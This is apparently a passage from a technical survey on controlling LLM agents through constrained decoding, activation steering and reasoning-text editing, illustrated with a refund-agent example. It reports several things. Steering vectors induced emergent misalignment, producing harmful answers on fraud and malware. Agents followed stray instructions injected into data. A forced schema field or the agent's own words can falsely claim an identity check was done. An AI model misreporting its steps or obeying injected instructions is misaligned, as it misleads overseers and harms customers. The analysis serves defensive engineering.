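Unlike a format such as JSON, some patterns affect whether an answer is right, because they exclude options that cannot be right, such as parameters that a tool does not have. Maninger and colleagues tested such patterns on code that calls web services. They translated each service's published specification into regular expressions that allowed only existing addresses, request methods and parameters. Required parameters had to appear before a call could end, and none could appear twice. They then ran 24 open models, most of them both with and without the constraints, on 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack.

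Without constraints, the models used a non-existent combination of address and method in 31% of complete calls. When the prompt already supplied the right address and method, 39% of the calls contained a parameter that did not exist. The constraints reduced both rates to zero. Average correctness rose from 13% to 28% for complete calls and from 26% to 57% when the models only had to fill in the parameters. With constraints, the 70-billion-parameter version of Code Llama filled in parameters correctly in 72% of tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-4o without constraints.

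These are large gains, but most of the complete calls were still wrong. A call that uses only real parameters can still omit one that the task needs or give one the wrong value. Among models that could write working code at all, the constraints also reduced the share of complete calls that ran from 92% to 81%, which Maninger and colleagues suggest may be due to the distortion that masking causes. On 28 further tasks from real software projects, 6 of 23 models were less accurate at writing complete calls with the constraints. When the code passed a variable instead of a fixed value, the constraints could not control what the variable contained.

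A mask can make the contents of a call worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn 200 meeting requests into calendar calls. Every call was valid whether the format was only requested in the prompt or enforced by a mask, but 91.5% were correct with the prompt alone and only 48.0% with the mask. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. One call booked 180 minutes instead of the requested 30 but was otherwise correct, and a calendar would have accepted it.

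The model is far smaller than those that run most agents, so we can infer little about a current refund agent from the size of the drop. But the test does show why validity is a poor measure of success. The shop's software would catch a malformed refund and could have the model try again, but it would pay a well-formed refund of the wrong amount.

### Guidance by classifiers

Some rules, such as stating the refund terms clearly, depend on meaning and have no formal pattern. For these, classifier-guided decoding replaces the mask with a second model that estimates, for each candidate token, how likely the finished text is to have the desired property. The software multiplies each token's probability by this estimate and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a reply might begin with "Refunding", at 0.60, or "Before", at 0.40, and the classifier estimates that the reply will state the terms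 clearly with probability 0.1 after "Refunding" and 0.8 after "Before". The products are 0.06 and 0.32, so rescaling raises the probability of "Before" to 0.84.

This is the same calculation as in grammar-aligned decoding, with a learned estimate in place of the true chance of a valid ending. Dang and colleagues list GeDi, FUDGE and NADO as methods that train classifiers for this purpose, and note that none guarantees that the output meets the constraint. A related method, DExperts, steers a model away from toxic language by combining it with two others, one serving as a good example and one as a bad example. Ramnauth and colleagues observe that all these kinds of decoding controls mostly affect surface properties rather than deeper meaning. A classifier might make the refund agent mention the terms more often, but it cannot establish that the customer agreed to them.

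### The refund procedure as a pattern

Masks enforce the order of steps best when the whole sequence is in one piece of text. For example, an agent might first write a plan as a list of tool names, which ordinary software then carries out. The mask can run the automaton for R1 on the list and allow `open_order` only after `verify_identity` has appeared.

It can also enforce R5 on the plan, which a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot do. After `issue_refund`, the mask blocks the list's closing bracket until `send_notice` has appeared. The model can then finish the list only by writing the missing step, although it could keep adding other steps until it reaches the length limit. The masks by Dang and colleagues that count the remaining tokens would prevent that overrun too.

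But the guarantee covers only the plan. R1 requires the identity check to succeed, and a plan can only include the check as a step. If the customer gives the wrong postcode, the software that carries out the plan has to stop before it opens the order. The guarantee has a similar gap for R2, because the plan can include a question about the terms but not the customer's reply.

Most agents decide on each call after reading the previous result, instead of writing a full plan in advance. A fixed schema for `issue_refund` accepts a refund that comes too early or repeats an earlier one, because only the trace shows whether the refund is allowed. To prevent such calls, the software has to use the trace, either to update the mask or to have a solver check each proposed call.

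Developers sometimes add a mandatory field such as `"identity_checked":"yes"` to confirm that the model performed a step. If the schema allows only "yes", the mask forces the model to write it. A model that would have written "no" 80% of the time now writes "yes" every time, even when it hasn't made the check. If the schema also allows "no", the model can still write "yes" without having made the check. The software should therefore fill in the field from the trace.

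A four-digit pattern for the order number matches every order in the shop, including other customers' orders. After the identity check, the software could build a schema that lists only this customer's orders. This would prevent the agent from refunding a stranger's order, though it could still pick the wrong one of the customer's own. On Claude Fable 5.2, the developer would have to do this without editing the original tool list.

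The shop can enforce R3 without a mask, whatever the model writes, by removing the destination field from the call and having the refund tool look up the original payment method in the order's records.

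## Changing the model's hidden activations

Activation steering adds a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the hidden activations between the network's layers while the model generates. It acts earlier than a mask, which changes the logits after the network has finished its calculation. Researchers have used steering to make models write in Spanish, keep replies short or sound less negative, and a shop might hope to use it to make an agent check identities. The method doesn't change the weights or take up room in the prompt. But it needs access to the activations, so the shop could use it only on a model it runs itself.

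### From contrasting prompts to a vector

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built vectors for instructions about format, length and wording in three steps:

1. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one of them contained the instruction.
2. They ran the model on both, recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, and averaged the differences.
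3. While the model answered new prompts, they added a multiple of this average at one chosen layer, at every token.

If xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ are the activations for pair i with and without the instruction, and there are N pairs, then:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the activation at the current token, x′ replaces it, and α sets the strength. A negative α steers away from the behaviour.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the shop writes three customer messages, runs each with and without R1 in the prompt, and records these made-up activations:

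| Customer's message | Without R1 | With R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an order number | (1, 2) | (6, 4) | (5, 2) |
| Sounds angry | (2, 0) | (6, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Asks for a quick refund | (0, 1) | (3, 5) | (3, 4) |

The average difference is (4, 3). If the activation in a new conversation is (2, 1), steering with α = 1 moves it to (6, 4), close to the activations for the first two prompts with R1.

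The remaining layers turn the changed activation into logits. In the earlier "First I will" example, suppose steering with α = 1 adds 1 to the logit of "verify". The probability of "verify" rises from 0.55 to 0.77, and that of "refund" falls from 0.35 to 0.18. If α = 2 adds 2 to the logit, the probability of "refund" falls to 0.08. In a real network, the change in the logit is rarely so proportional to α. The wrong word always remains possible, as it does with a prompt.

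The choice of pairs matters, particularly for prohibitions. When Stolfo and colleagues added a vector built from instructions to avoid a word, the model became more likely to write that word. They got the intended effect by subtracting a vector built from instructions to include the word. A vector built from "do not open the order" might similarly make the model more likely to open the order, so the shop would do better to build one for verifying the customer.

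Averaging also removes whatever differs from pair to pair. One instruction in the test required the reply to end with a specific sentence that varied between prompts. The average could not represent all of these sentences, and steering helped little. For the same reason, a vector might make an agent more likely to check payment details, but it cannot specify which card R3 allows.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

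Researchers usually steer a layer near the middle of the model, because early layers mostly process individual words and the next token is almost settled by the last layers. They find the best layer by trial. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) first tried every layer at one positive and one negative strength, then tested the nine layers around the best one at nine strengths each. Researchers have to repeat the search for each behaviour and model.

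Stolfo and colleagues asked the small model Phi-3 for a film plot while steering it towards brevity at different strengths. It wrote 15 sentences at strength 0, three at strength 20, and a single 23-word sentence at strength 40. Steering too strongly can make the text repetitive or meaningless.

For format instructions, the same researchers recalculated the strength at each token. They rescaled v to length 1 to get a direction u, and measured the position of an activation x along u as x · u. Then they moved each activation along u to the average position of prompts containing the instruction. In the refund example, u is (0.8, 0.6), and the three prompts with R1 lie at 7.2, 6.6 and 5.4, which average 6.4. The new activation (2, 1) lies at 2.2, so it moves forward by 4.2. An activation of (6, 3) lies at 6.6, so it moves back by 0.2.

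### Steering only when it is needed

A method called MERA uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict whether the model is about to make an error. It steers the activations only if the prediction passes a threshold, and it steers harder when the predicted error is larger.

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes MERA and proposes an alternative that limits the damage from steering too hard. The method collects activations from prompts on which the model shows the desired behaviour and finds the region that contains 95% of them. At each token, it uses the largest steering strength that keeps the activation inside this region. If no strength can do this, it brings the activation as close to the region as possible.

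In their comparison across seven tasks and six models, in-distribution steering scored 0.38 on average, MERA 0.32, and the better of two fixed strengths 0.20, where higher is better. But results varied widely. On a test of general knowledge with Qwen-2.5-7B, in-distribution steering scored −0.49 and MERA −0.51, while both fixed strengths scored slightly above zero. An adaptive strength therefore still needs testing on the task it will be used for.

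### The smallest sufficient change

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, offers a stricter version of this idea. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) seeks the smallest change that brings an activation into an allowed region. It trains a linear probe at each layer to score activations, for example by the probability that the text is toxic. The user then sets the range of allowed scores.

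The score is ν(w · x), where w holds the probe's weights and ν is a function that converts the product into a score. If the score is below the minimum m, the smallest sufficient change is:

θ = (ν⁻¹(m) − w · x) w / ‖w‖²

A matching formula applies above the maximum, and θ is zero within the range. The method moves the activation to the nearest point of the allowed region. Minimising the changes at all layers together would be ideal, but this has no exact formula, so Cheng and Amo Alonso treat each layer separately.

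In the refund example, let w be (0.8, 0.6), let ν leave the product unchanged, and let the minimum be 5. The activation (2, 1) scores 2.2, so the method adds 2.8 × (0.8, 0.6), or (2.24, 1.68). The result, (4.24, 2.68), scores 5. The activation (6, 3) already scores 6.6, so the method leaves it unchanged.

The method guarantees that the probe's score ends up in the allowed range at every steered layer, but it doesn't guarantee that the text will be as intended. That would require the probe to be right about every activation the model could reach, which Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge rarely happens. In their experiments, even the most extreme settings didn't remove all toxic or negative text, although the activations scored as intended.

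The gap widened on unfamiliar text. The method used probes trained to tell English from Spanish to push the small Gemma 2 model towards Spanish. A classifier gave the model's output an average 91% probability of being Spanish on familiar kinds of text, 61% on parliamentary proceedings and 29% on computer code. Llama 3 8B did much better, at 99%, 99% and 89%. Similarly, if a shop trained its probe on polite customers, the method could work less well with angry ones. Even a perfect "verification" score at every layer wouldn't guarantee the right action, since the agent could still call `open_order`.

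### What steering adds to written instructions

A shop can put its rules in the prompt, so the useful comparison is between a prompt alone and a prompt with steering. Stolfo and colleagues tested four small models on 163 prompts with format instructions, such as answering in lowercase. Without the instruction in the prompt, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%. With the instruction, the models already complied in 60% to 90% of cases, and steering notably improved compliance for only two of the four. The written instruction raised compliance more than steering did, which is a reason to use steering alongside the instruction rather than in place of it.

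A newer method strengthens the model's attention to the instruction itself. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, change the keys, which are vectors that help determine how much attention each earlier token receives. Their system, DIRECTER, works as follows at each step:

1. It calculates the next-token distribution without steering.
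2. It multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100 and calculates the distribution again.
3. It accepts the steered distribution if its top token had at least half the probability of the original top token before steering.
4. Otherwise it halves the number of steered layers, keeping the most influential ones, and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses the original distribution.

Kang and Kim tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, mainly against two methods, PASTA and SpotLight, that also redirect attention to the instruction but have no such check. The average covers seven scores from three benchmarks:

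| Method | Prompts with all instructions followed | Correct format in mathematics | Correct answers in mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 70.0 |
| Examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 98.9% | 87.1% | 71.2 |
| PASTA, tuned | 76.5% | 98.9% | 62.7% | 71.0 |
| SpotLight, tuned | 76.3% | 95.4% | 78.7% | 72.1 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8% | 99.1% | 86.9% | 76.5 |

PASTA got the format right but caused many wrong answers. DIRECTER improved both format and correctness, but slowed generation by about 16%. Examples in the prompt did just as well as DIRECTER in mathematics, and they work on any hosted model. DIRECTER's advantage also varied with the model. On the instruction benchmark, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.5% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 61.3% to 61.6% for the smallest Llama.

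DIRECTER's quality check would also let some violations through, and the method can do less the more certain the model is about the wrong step. Suppose the agent is about to write "refund", which has a probability of 0.60, while "verify" has a probability of 0.25. Even if steering made "verify" the top token, DIRECTER would reject the change because 0.25 is less than half of 0.60.

### Vectors drawn from an agent's past runs

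Those experiments used single replies. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) steered agents through tasks with many steps. The system stores activations from past runs and, when a new task arrives, looks up those from the most similar old tasks. It builds a vector by comparing successful runs with failed runs of the same task. For tasks where successes are rare, it instead compares the useful steps of a failed run with steps that repeated a command or caused an error. It then adds the vector to the model's activations at every token of the new run.

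The tests covered household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and following directions in a small grid world (BabyAI). The scores below are for Qwen3-8B. They are success rates for ALFWorld and average rewards for the others:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39.6 | 46.3 | 25.0 | 11.7 | 30.6 |
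| One vector for a whole dataset | 47.0 | 20.7 | 9.2 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| Written workflows in the prompt | 62.7 | 48.9 | 29.6 | 10.4 | 37.9 |
| Neural Procedural Memory | 56.7 | 48.2 | 26.1 | 14.3 | 36.3 |
| Workflows and memory vectors | 66.4 | 53.9 | 31.9 | 15.3 | 41.9 |

Vectors fitted to the task worked much better than those built from the whole dataset, which often made results worse. Written workflows beat the fitted vectors on average, and combining the two worked best. The same was true of the two smaller models, where adding vectors to the workflows raised scores by 1.8 and 3.4 points.

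This is the best evidence that steering can help an agent through a task, but it measures whether the agent got the right result, not whether it followed the procedure. In CXBench, about 80% of the runs with correct results broke some part of the process. If the shop sorted its past runs by result, it would count such runs as good examples, and the vector might steer the agent toward skipping the identity check. The second contrast could also miss violations, since an agent can open an order too early without repeating a command or causing an error. Before building a vector, the shop would have to sort its runs with the automata for its rules.

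### Unreliable vectors

A steering vector that works on average can have no effect on a particular prompt, or steer the model the wrong way. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for ways to predict these failures. Braun tested vectors on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of an AI assistant.

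Two measurements predicted which behaviours would respond reliably to steering. The first is how closely the individual differences agree in direction. In the refund example, their average cosine similarity to v is 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Differences of (10, −3), (−2, 9) and (4, 3) would give the same vector, (4, 3), but their average similarity to it is only 0.67. The second is how well the activations with and without the behaviour separate along the vector. A developer can calculate both before steering, and a poor result suggests that no single direction captures the behaviour.

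A vector that works on one kind of task may not work on another. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted 36 vectors for writing styles on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. Bullet points, a formal tone and a step-by-step structure were among the easiest styles to produce, while rhyme and if-then phrasing were among the hardest. Many vectors lost much of their effect, and a few gained, when the task changed from the short questions used for extraction to writing summaries and emails. Producing a step-by-step layout also doesn't ensure that an agent follows a procedure, because it can list its steps neatly and still take them in the wrong order.

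Combining vectors was even harder. With two styles, each style's strength fell by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the method of combination. On Qwen, the method that kept the text most coherent also weakened the styles most. With four vectors, most methods produced little or no trace of the styles on average. Writing styles differ from refund rules, but these results give little reason to expect five vectors, one per rule, to work together.

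### Damage to other abilities and to safety

Raj measured how strongly a model can be steered before the steering harms abilities it was not meant to change. The study covered four models and seven behaviours, including refusal, flattery and a preference for immediate rewards. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions.

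The effects on behaviour were similar on the old and new questions, with a correlation of 0.945, but the limits on damage carried over less well. Of the settings that used any steering, 37.5% passed both tests when the limit was 1 point, 72.7% when it was 3 points and 76.8% when it was 5.

The low figure for the strictest limit probably makes the harm look greater than it was. A setting passed only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above the limit. Suppose an intervention changed 5% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Overall accuracy would stay the same, but the lower end of the interval would be about one percentage point below zero. More worryingly, some settings that respected the limits reduced abilities that Raj had not included in the selection, and effects on two-choice questions did not always carry over to free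 text. A refund agent would therefore need tests of its arithmetic, tool use and ability to follow the other four rules.

Steering can also weaken safety training. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model on the same 6,000 programming prompts, then added the average difference to the original model's activations. The steered model gave harmful answers to requests in all 16 categories tested, including fraud and malware, although this difference was computed only from programming prompts. The effect grew with steering strength up to a point, then fell as the text became incoherent.

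In a 2026 study by Xiong and colleagues, described by Cao and colleagues, vectors meant to reduce needless refusals and to produce formats such as JSON also made models easier to trick into harmful answers. This is more relevant to a shop than vectors built from a model trained to do harm, which a shop is unlikely to use. A vector that makes a refund agent more likely to finish its task might also make it more likely to pay a fraudster's PayPal account. The tests for R3 should therefore be repeated with steering switched on.

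### Why a constant vector cannot keep steps in order

R1 requires different behaviour before and after the identity check, but a constant vector stays the same throughout. If it makes verification more likely at the start of the session, it still does so after the check has succeeded, when the agent should open the order. The agent may then ask for the postcode again. Lowering the vector's strength reduces this problem but also the benefit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own system, which uses the same vector through all stages of a task.

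Adaptive methods respond to activations, which depend on the earlier conversation. A probe might learn to distinguish verified customers from unverified ones, and steering could stop once the probe detected a successful check. But the conversation contains the agent's claims as well as the results of its tool calls. If the agent wrote "I have verified your identity" without making the verification call, the probe could easily misclassify the customer as verified.

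Timing is a further difficulty. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, argue that ordinary steering vectors capture behaviour already present in the text. Using four reasoning models and six behaviours, they trained one set of probes on final answers and another on every sentence up to and including the final answer. The second set identified the likelier outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, while the first was much worse at predicting what a model would go on to do. Even at 91% accuracy, a probe used to warn that an agent is about to skip the identity check would be wrong in about one case in eleven.

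It is safer to keep the history outside the model. Software can run the automata for the rules on the trace and choose the vector according to their states:

| What the trace shows | Vector | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| No successful identity check | Verification | The agent asks for the customer's details |
| Check succeeded, no refund paid | None | The agent works normally |
| Refund paid, no notice sent | Notice | The agent calls `send_notice` |

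Only one steering vector is active at a time, which avoids the losses from combining them. However, the old vector still has some influence after a switch, because models save time by storing the keys and values they calculated for earlier tokens, including those calculated while the old vector was active. To remove that influence completely, the software would have to reprocess the conversation.

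None of the steering experiments described here tested such a switch, so its effect on ordering rules is unknown. Even if a switch cut the share of sessions in which the agent opens the order too early from 5% to 1%, some violations would remain. The tracker that chooses the vector already detects that the check is missing, so the same software could refuse the call to `open_order` without access to activations. Steering would then reduce the number of refused calls. It could be slightly more useful for R5, which refusing calls cannot enforce.

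### Habits that are hard to write as rules

Steering may be more useful against general habits, such as rushing to a conclusion. An instruction not to rush doesn't specify a particular step, and code cannot easily check whether the model followed it. A steering vector can be built from only examples of hasty and careful work. It also acts with the same strength at every token, while the rules in a prompt become a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. Stolfo and colleagues steered at every token partly because models drift from their instructions, but they did not test long conversations.

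The closest evidence comes from a household task in which Zhao and colleagues had an agent find an object and heat it. The run took 33 steps without steering and 14 with a vector made from whole successful and failed runs. A vector made from the good and bad steps of failed runs strengthened activity associated with searching and weakened activity associated with stopping too early. This is the kind of change a shop would want, but it is a single example, and they did not count how often agents stopped early across all tasks. Raj's vectors for and against immediate rewards are also related, but they were selected on two-choice questions, which do not show whether an agent will wait for the result of a check.

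Changing activations may not be the best way to correct such habits in models that reason at length before answering. Kortukov and colleagues found that it often lowered output quality, whereas using their probes to choose between candidate sentences of the model's reasoning caused almost no loss.

A direct test would be simple for anyone who runs an open model. Skipped lookups are a good measure of haste because they were common in the MANTRA tests. The shop could run the same sessions with the prompt alone, with a written reminder to check everything first, and with a steering vector, then count the skipped lookups and the customers served correctly. It should also try a random vector of the same length, because almost any disturbance to the activations can change what an agent does.

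## Editing the reasoning text as it is written

Many models write intermediate steps before they answer or call a tool. Unlike hidden activations, this reasoning text is in plain language, so someone who knows a company's refund rules but not neural networks can point to the sentence where an agent goes wrong. In trajectory editing, software changes that sentence while the model is still writing, and the model continues from the changed text.

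### Three kinds of edit

Suppose the refund agent has written "The customer gave an order number, so I can open the order", and nobody has checked the customer's identity. Answer Engineering, the system built by Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, can make three kinds of edit:

- **Replace a past span.** The software swaps "so I can open the order" for a prepared alternative, such as "so I need to verify the customer first".
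- **Roll back.** The software returns to the word "so", has the model write several other continuations, discards those that break the rule and keeps the most probable of the rest. If none are left, it uses a prepared sentence.
- **Insert a required statement.** Once the agent has written that a refund went through, the software adds "I still have to send the written notice".

Generation can resume after any of these because the next-token distribution depends only on the text so far. If the software replaces tokens i to j with new wording c, the model continues from:

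x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ c xⱼ₊₁ … xₜ

The software has to recalculate the stored keys and values from the first changed token onwards. The model then continues as it would if it had written the new text itself.

Replacing a span leaves the later text unchanged, although the model wrote it in response to the old wording. If the agent wrote "The customer is verified. Next I will open order 4812" and the software corrects only the first sentence, the plan to open the order remains. Rolling back avoids this by discarding the text that followed the error.

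When several candidates satisfy the rule, Answer Engineering picks the one with the highest score:

s(c) = log P(c | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

With made-up probabilities, the model might continue after "so" with "I can open the order" (0.60), "I should verify the customer first" (0.25) or "I should ask which item is faulty" (0.05). The rule excludes the first, so the second is chosen as the more probable of the remaining two. The score measures how well the wording fits the text before it, not whether it is true, so whoever writes a rule must check that every prepared sentence is correct. The score also tends to favour short sentences, because each extra token lowers the total probability.

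### Choosing between lines of reasoning

A more common way to improve reasoning is to generate several versions and choose one. In self-consistency, the model writes several complete lines of reasoning and software takes the most frequent answer. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) branches a single line of reasoning into a tree and collects the answers from all the branches.

Selecting among several runs can only return what the model has written. If an agent skips the identity check in 80% of its runs, four independent runs will all skip it 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and a majority vote makes skipping more likely than in a single run. An edit can add the missing step even if the model would rarely have written it.

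Process reward models are trained to score each intermediate step, and software usually uses the scores to choose between candidates. A shop is unlikely to find one for its refund rules. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) write in *interwhen* that these models do not exist for the vast majority of real tasks, and that each new one requires training. Garcia (2026) suggests in *The Last Word Often Wins* that they may also score stating an answer higher than the reasoning behind it. General-purpose models used as judges have a similar weakness. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which judges tended to confirm the answer instead of checking the steps.

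Kortukov and colleagues also use their probes to select between candidate sentences. Small differences in wording can matter. In one of their examples, a model complied with a request 70% of the time after opening its reasoning with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time after "Alright, so I need to". But the method cannot supply a step that none of the candidates contains.

The interwhen system combines rollback with checks written in code. At intervals, a copy of the run extracts the facts that the checks need, such as the moves made so far in a maze, while the original continues. If a check fails, the software discards everything written since the copy was made, adds an explanation of the error and lets the model continue. After five failed corrections, it returns no solution. With Qwen3-30B and up to four attempts, interwhen solved 97.9% of maze puzzles, compared with 88.8% when the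 same checks examined only finished answers. Tree of Thoughts, which searches over many partial lines of reasoning, used 7 to 18 times as many tokens as ordinary reasoning across the puzzle, logic and coding tasks.

A maze has exact rules, which most workplaces lack. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, interwhen checks tool calls rather than reasoning text. Checks generated from the written policy raised Qwen3-30B's score only from 32% to 42%. The score reached 71% after the researchers added checks based on failures in a few runs, and 88% when a small model also listed the tool calls that each request needed. One added check required exactly 2 GB of extra data where the policy allowed at most 2 GB, so part of the gain came from learning what the benchmark expected.

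### Inserting a sentence at the start

The simplest edit adds a sentence before the model starts reasoning. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes software that detects a trigger, such as the marker that opens the reasoning or the word "wait", and then appends text as if the model had written it. For a request to avoid commas, it added "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The method raised the accuracy of four open models by 3.0 to 6.7 points on a test of instructions that code can check.

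A second test put stray instructions inside the data that the model had to process, and measured how often the model ignored them. The inserted sentence reminded the model to follow only the instructions in the task itself:

| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder in the prompt | Sentence in the reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
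| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

The sentence helped every model, but a reminder in the prompt worked as well or better on two of them. Even with the best combination, R1-Qwen-32B followed a third of the stray instructions.

In a separate safety test, inserting text at the start of the reasoning worked better than inserting it in the middle or near the end, perhaps because a model is harder to redirect once it has reasoned at length in one direction. Longer safety instructions made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

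An inserted sentence might help only because it makes the model reason for longer. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", controls for this by also inserting a neutral sentence of the same length about careful reasoning. A shop that tests an inserted version of R1 should do the same. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a second model to choose a strategy and write a steering phrase at every step, instead of using fixed sentences.

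### Answer Engineering's clinical test

Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia tested all three kinds of edit on a medical procedure. Sudden sensorineural hearing loss, which arises in the inner ear or the nerve, needs urgent treatment, usually with steroids. Conductive hearing loss, in which something stops sound from reaching the inner ear, does not call for steroids in their experiment. Doctors can tell the two apart with a tuning fork. In the Weber test, they place the fork on the forehead. A patient with sensorineural loss hears it better in the good ear, and one with conductive loss hears it better in the bad ear. The Rinne test compares hearing through air with hearing through bone.

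Each rule has a trigger (a pattern in the text), a scope (the stretch of text it may change) and candidate edits. One rule fires when the patient has lost hearing in one ear, hears the Weber test sound louder in the other, and the model starts writing that the loss is conductive. The software then rolls back the text. If it needs a prepared sentence, it inserts, "The Weber finding should be interpreted in relation to the affected ear."

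After every token, the software checks for triggers. If several rules fire, it begins with the edit that changes the earliest token, because that edit may make the others unnecessary. It scores the candidate edits, applies the best compatible ones, recalculates the stored keys and values, and resumes generation.

The researchers ran Meditron3-8B, a medical model with eight billion parameters, on 1,000 synthetic cases of sudden sensorineural loss and 1,000 contrast cases of conductive loss. Templates varied the patient's age, the affected ear, the timing and irrelevant details such as allergies. An answer passed if it recommended steroids in the first set or did not recommend them in the second. The last two columns give the time per case relative to step-by-step reasoning:

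| Method | Sudden loss: passed | Contrast: passed | Time, sudden loss | Time, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 54.5% | 1.6% | 0.31× | 0.34× |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 58.9% | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Several full answers, invalid ones rejected | 39.5% | Not run | 4.49× | Not run |
| Rollback only | 40.3% | Not run | 3.15× | Not run |
| Replacement and insertion only | 33.7% | Not run | 0.96× | Not run |
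| All three kinds of edit | 83.5% | 77.9% | 2.78× | 1.33× |

The full system averaged 17.1 interventions per case of sudden loss, 15.4 of which enforced rules against wrong or premature conclusions. Two alternatives were enough to resolve half of these violations, and six were enough for 80%, but the software used up its whole allowance of alternatives in 8.7% of violations.

### What the result can support

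The unguided model passed 28% of all cases, while a program that always recommended steroids would pass 50%. The model recommended steroids in 98.4% of the contrast cases, where they were wrong, but in only 54.5% of the cases that needed them. Step-by-step reasoning raised the pass rate to 42%, but the model still recommended steroids more often when they were wrong (41.1%) than when they were needed (25.1%). Editing raised the pass rate to 81%, and was the only method tested on both sets under which the model recommended steroids more often when they were needed than when they were wrong.

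This is a large improvement, but much of it may come from correcting one systematic error. The researchers had seen the model misread the tuning-fork tests and wrote rules to correct this. None of the reported experiments tested the same rules in the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from editing the reasoning text and how much from telling the model how to read the tests.

Compared with step-by-step reasoning, rollback alone added 15 points on the cases of sudden loss, replacement and insertion without rollback added 9, and all three together added 58. One possible reason is an insertion rule that fires when the model names sudden sensorineural loss and adds that the condition "requires urgent treatment". Rollback helps the model reach that diagnosis more often, and the inserted sentence may then push it towards steroids, the treatment the test checks for. Garcia found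 that models with three to seven billion parameters often followed an explicit wrong answer at the end of correct reasoning, while a 32-billion-parameter model did so only about 1% of the time. Meditron3-8B is close in size to the smaller models, but the comparison is loose because a sentence about urgency is not an answer. A run with only this rule switched off would have shown whether it explains the gain.

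Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia reply that their rules never insert a diagnosis or recommend steroids. The model has to name the condition itself before the software mentions urgency. They also fixed the rules before the final test and applied the ban on premature diagnosis to both conditions. They consider the contrast cases their best evidence. Rules that simply favoured steroids should have lowered the pass rate on those cases, but it rose by 19 points.

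The contrast cases rule out a blanket push towards steroids, but they don't settle the question about the urgency sentence. A model that correctly diagnoses conductive loss never triggers that sentence, so the sentence could raise the score on one set without affecting the other.

The missing contrast runs also limit the comparison between methods. Step-by-step reasoning passed 251 cases of sudden loss. Rejecting invalid full answers corrected 308 of the cases it failed but spoiled 164 of the 251 it passed, and rollback alone corrected 272 and spoiled 120. These methods may have improved the model's judgement or only made it recommend steroids more often. Replacement and insertion were much safer, correcting 88 cases and spoiling two. The full system corrected 610 and spoiled 26.

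The single endpoint is also a narrow measure of care. An answer that recommended only urgent referral to a specialist failed, even though referral is part of the medical guidelines, while one that recommended steroids after bad reasoning passed. All the cases came from related templates, so 2,000 of them are weaker evidence about new patients than 2,000 independent records would be. The model always picked the most likely token, which makes the results repeatable but no more general. The results are good evidence that the method is feasible for one procedure, which is how the researchers present them.

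### When the model returns to its first idea

In their analysis of failures, Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia found that the software had usually detected the violation, but the model repeated it. In one run, the model opened by naming sudden sensorineural loss as the most likely diagnosis before looking at any of the tests. The software rewrote the opening, and the model named the diagnosis again in slightly different words. After a third failure, it began neutrally with "In this case, the patient presents with". In another run, the model misread the tuning-fork tests almost immediately after a neutral opening.

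Some of the 26 spoiled cases ended in a referral without steroids. In others, repeated corrections led the model to drop a correct reading of the tests. A small trial used a weaker medical model that tended to diagnose sudden loss whatever the symptoms. Editing greatly improved its final answers, but frequent corrections sometimes made the text repetitive or inconsistent.

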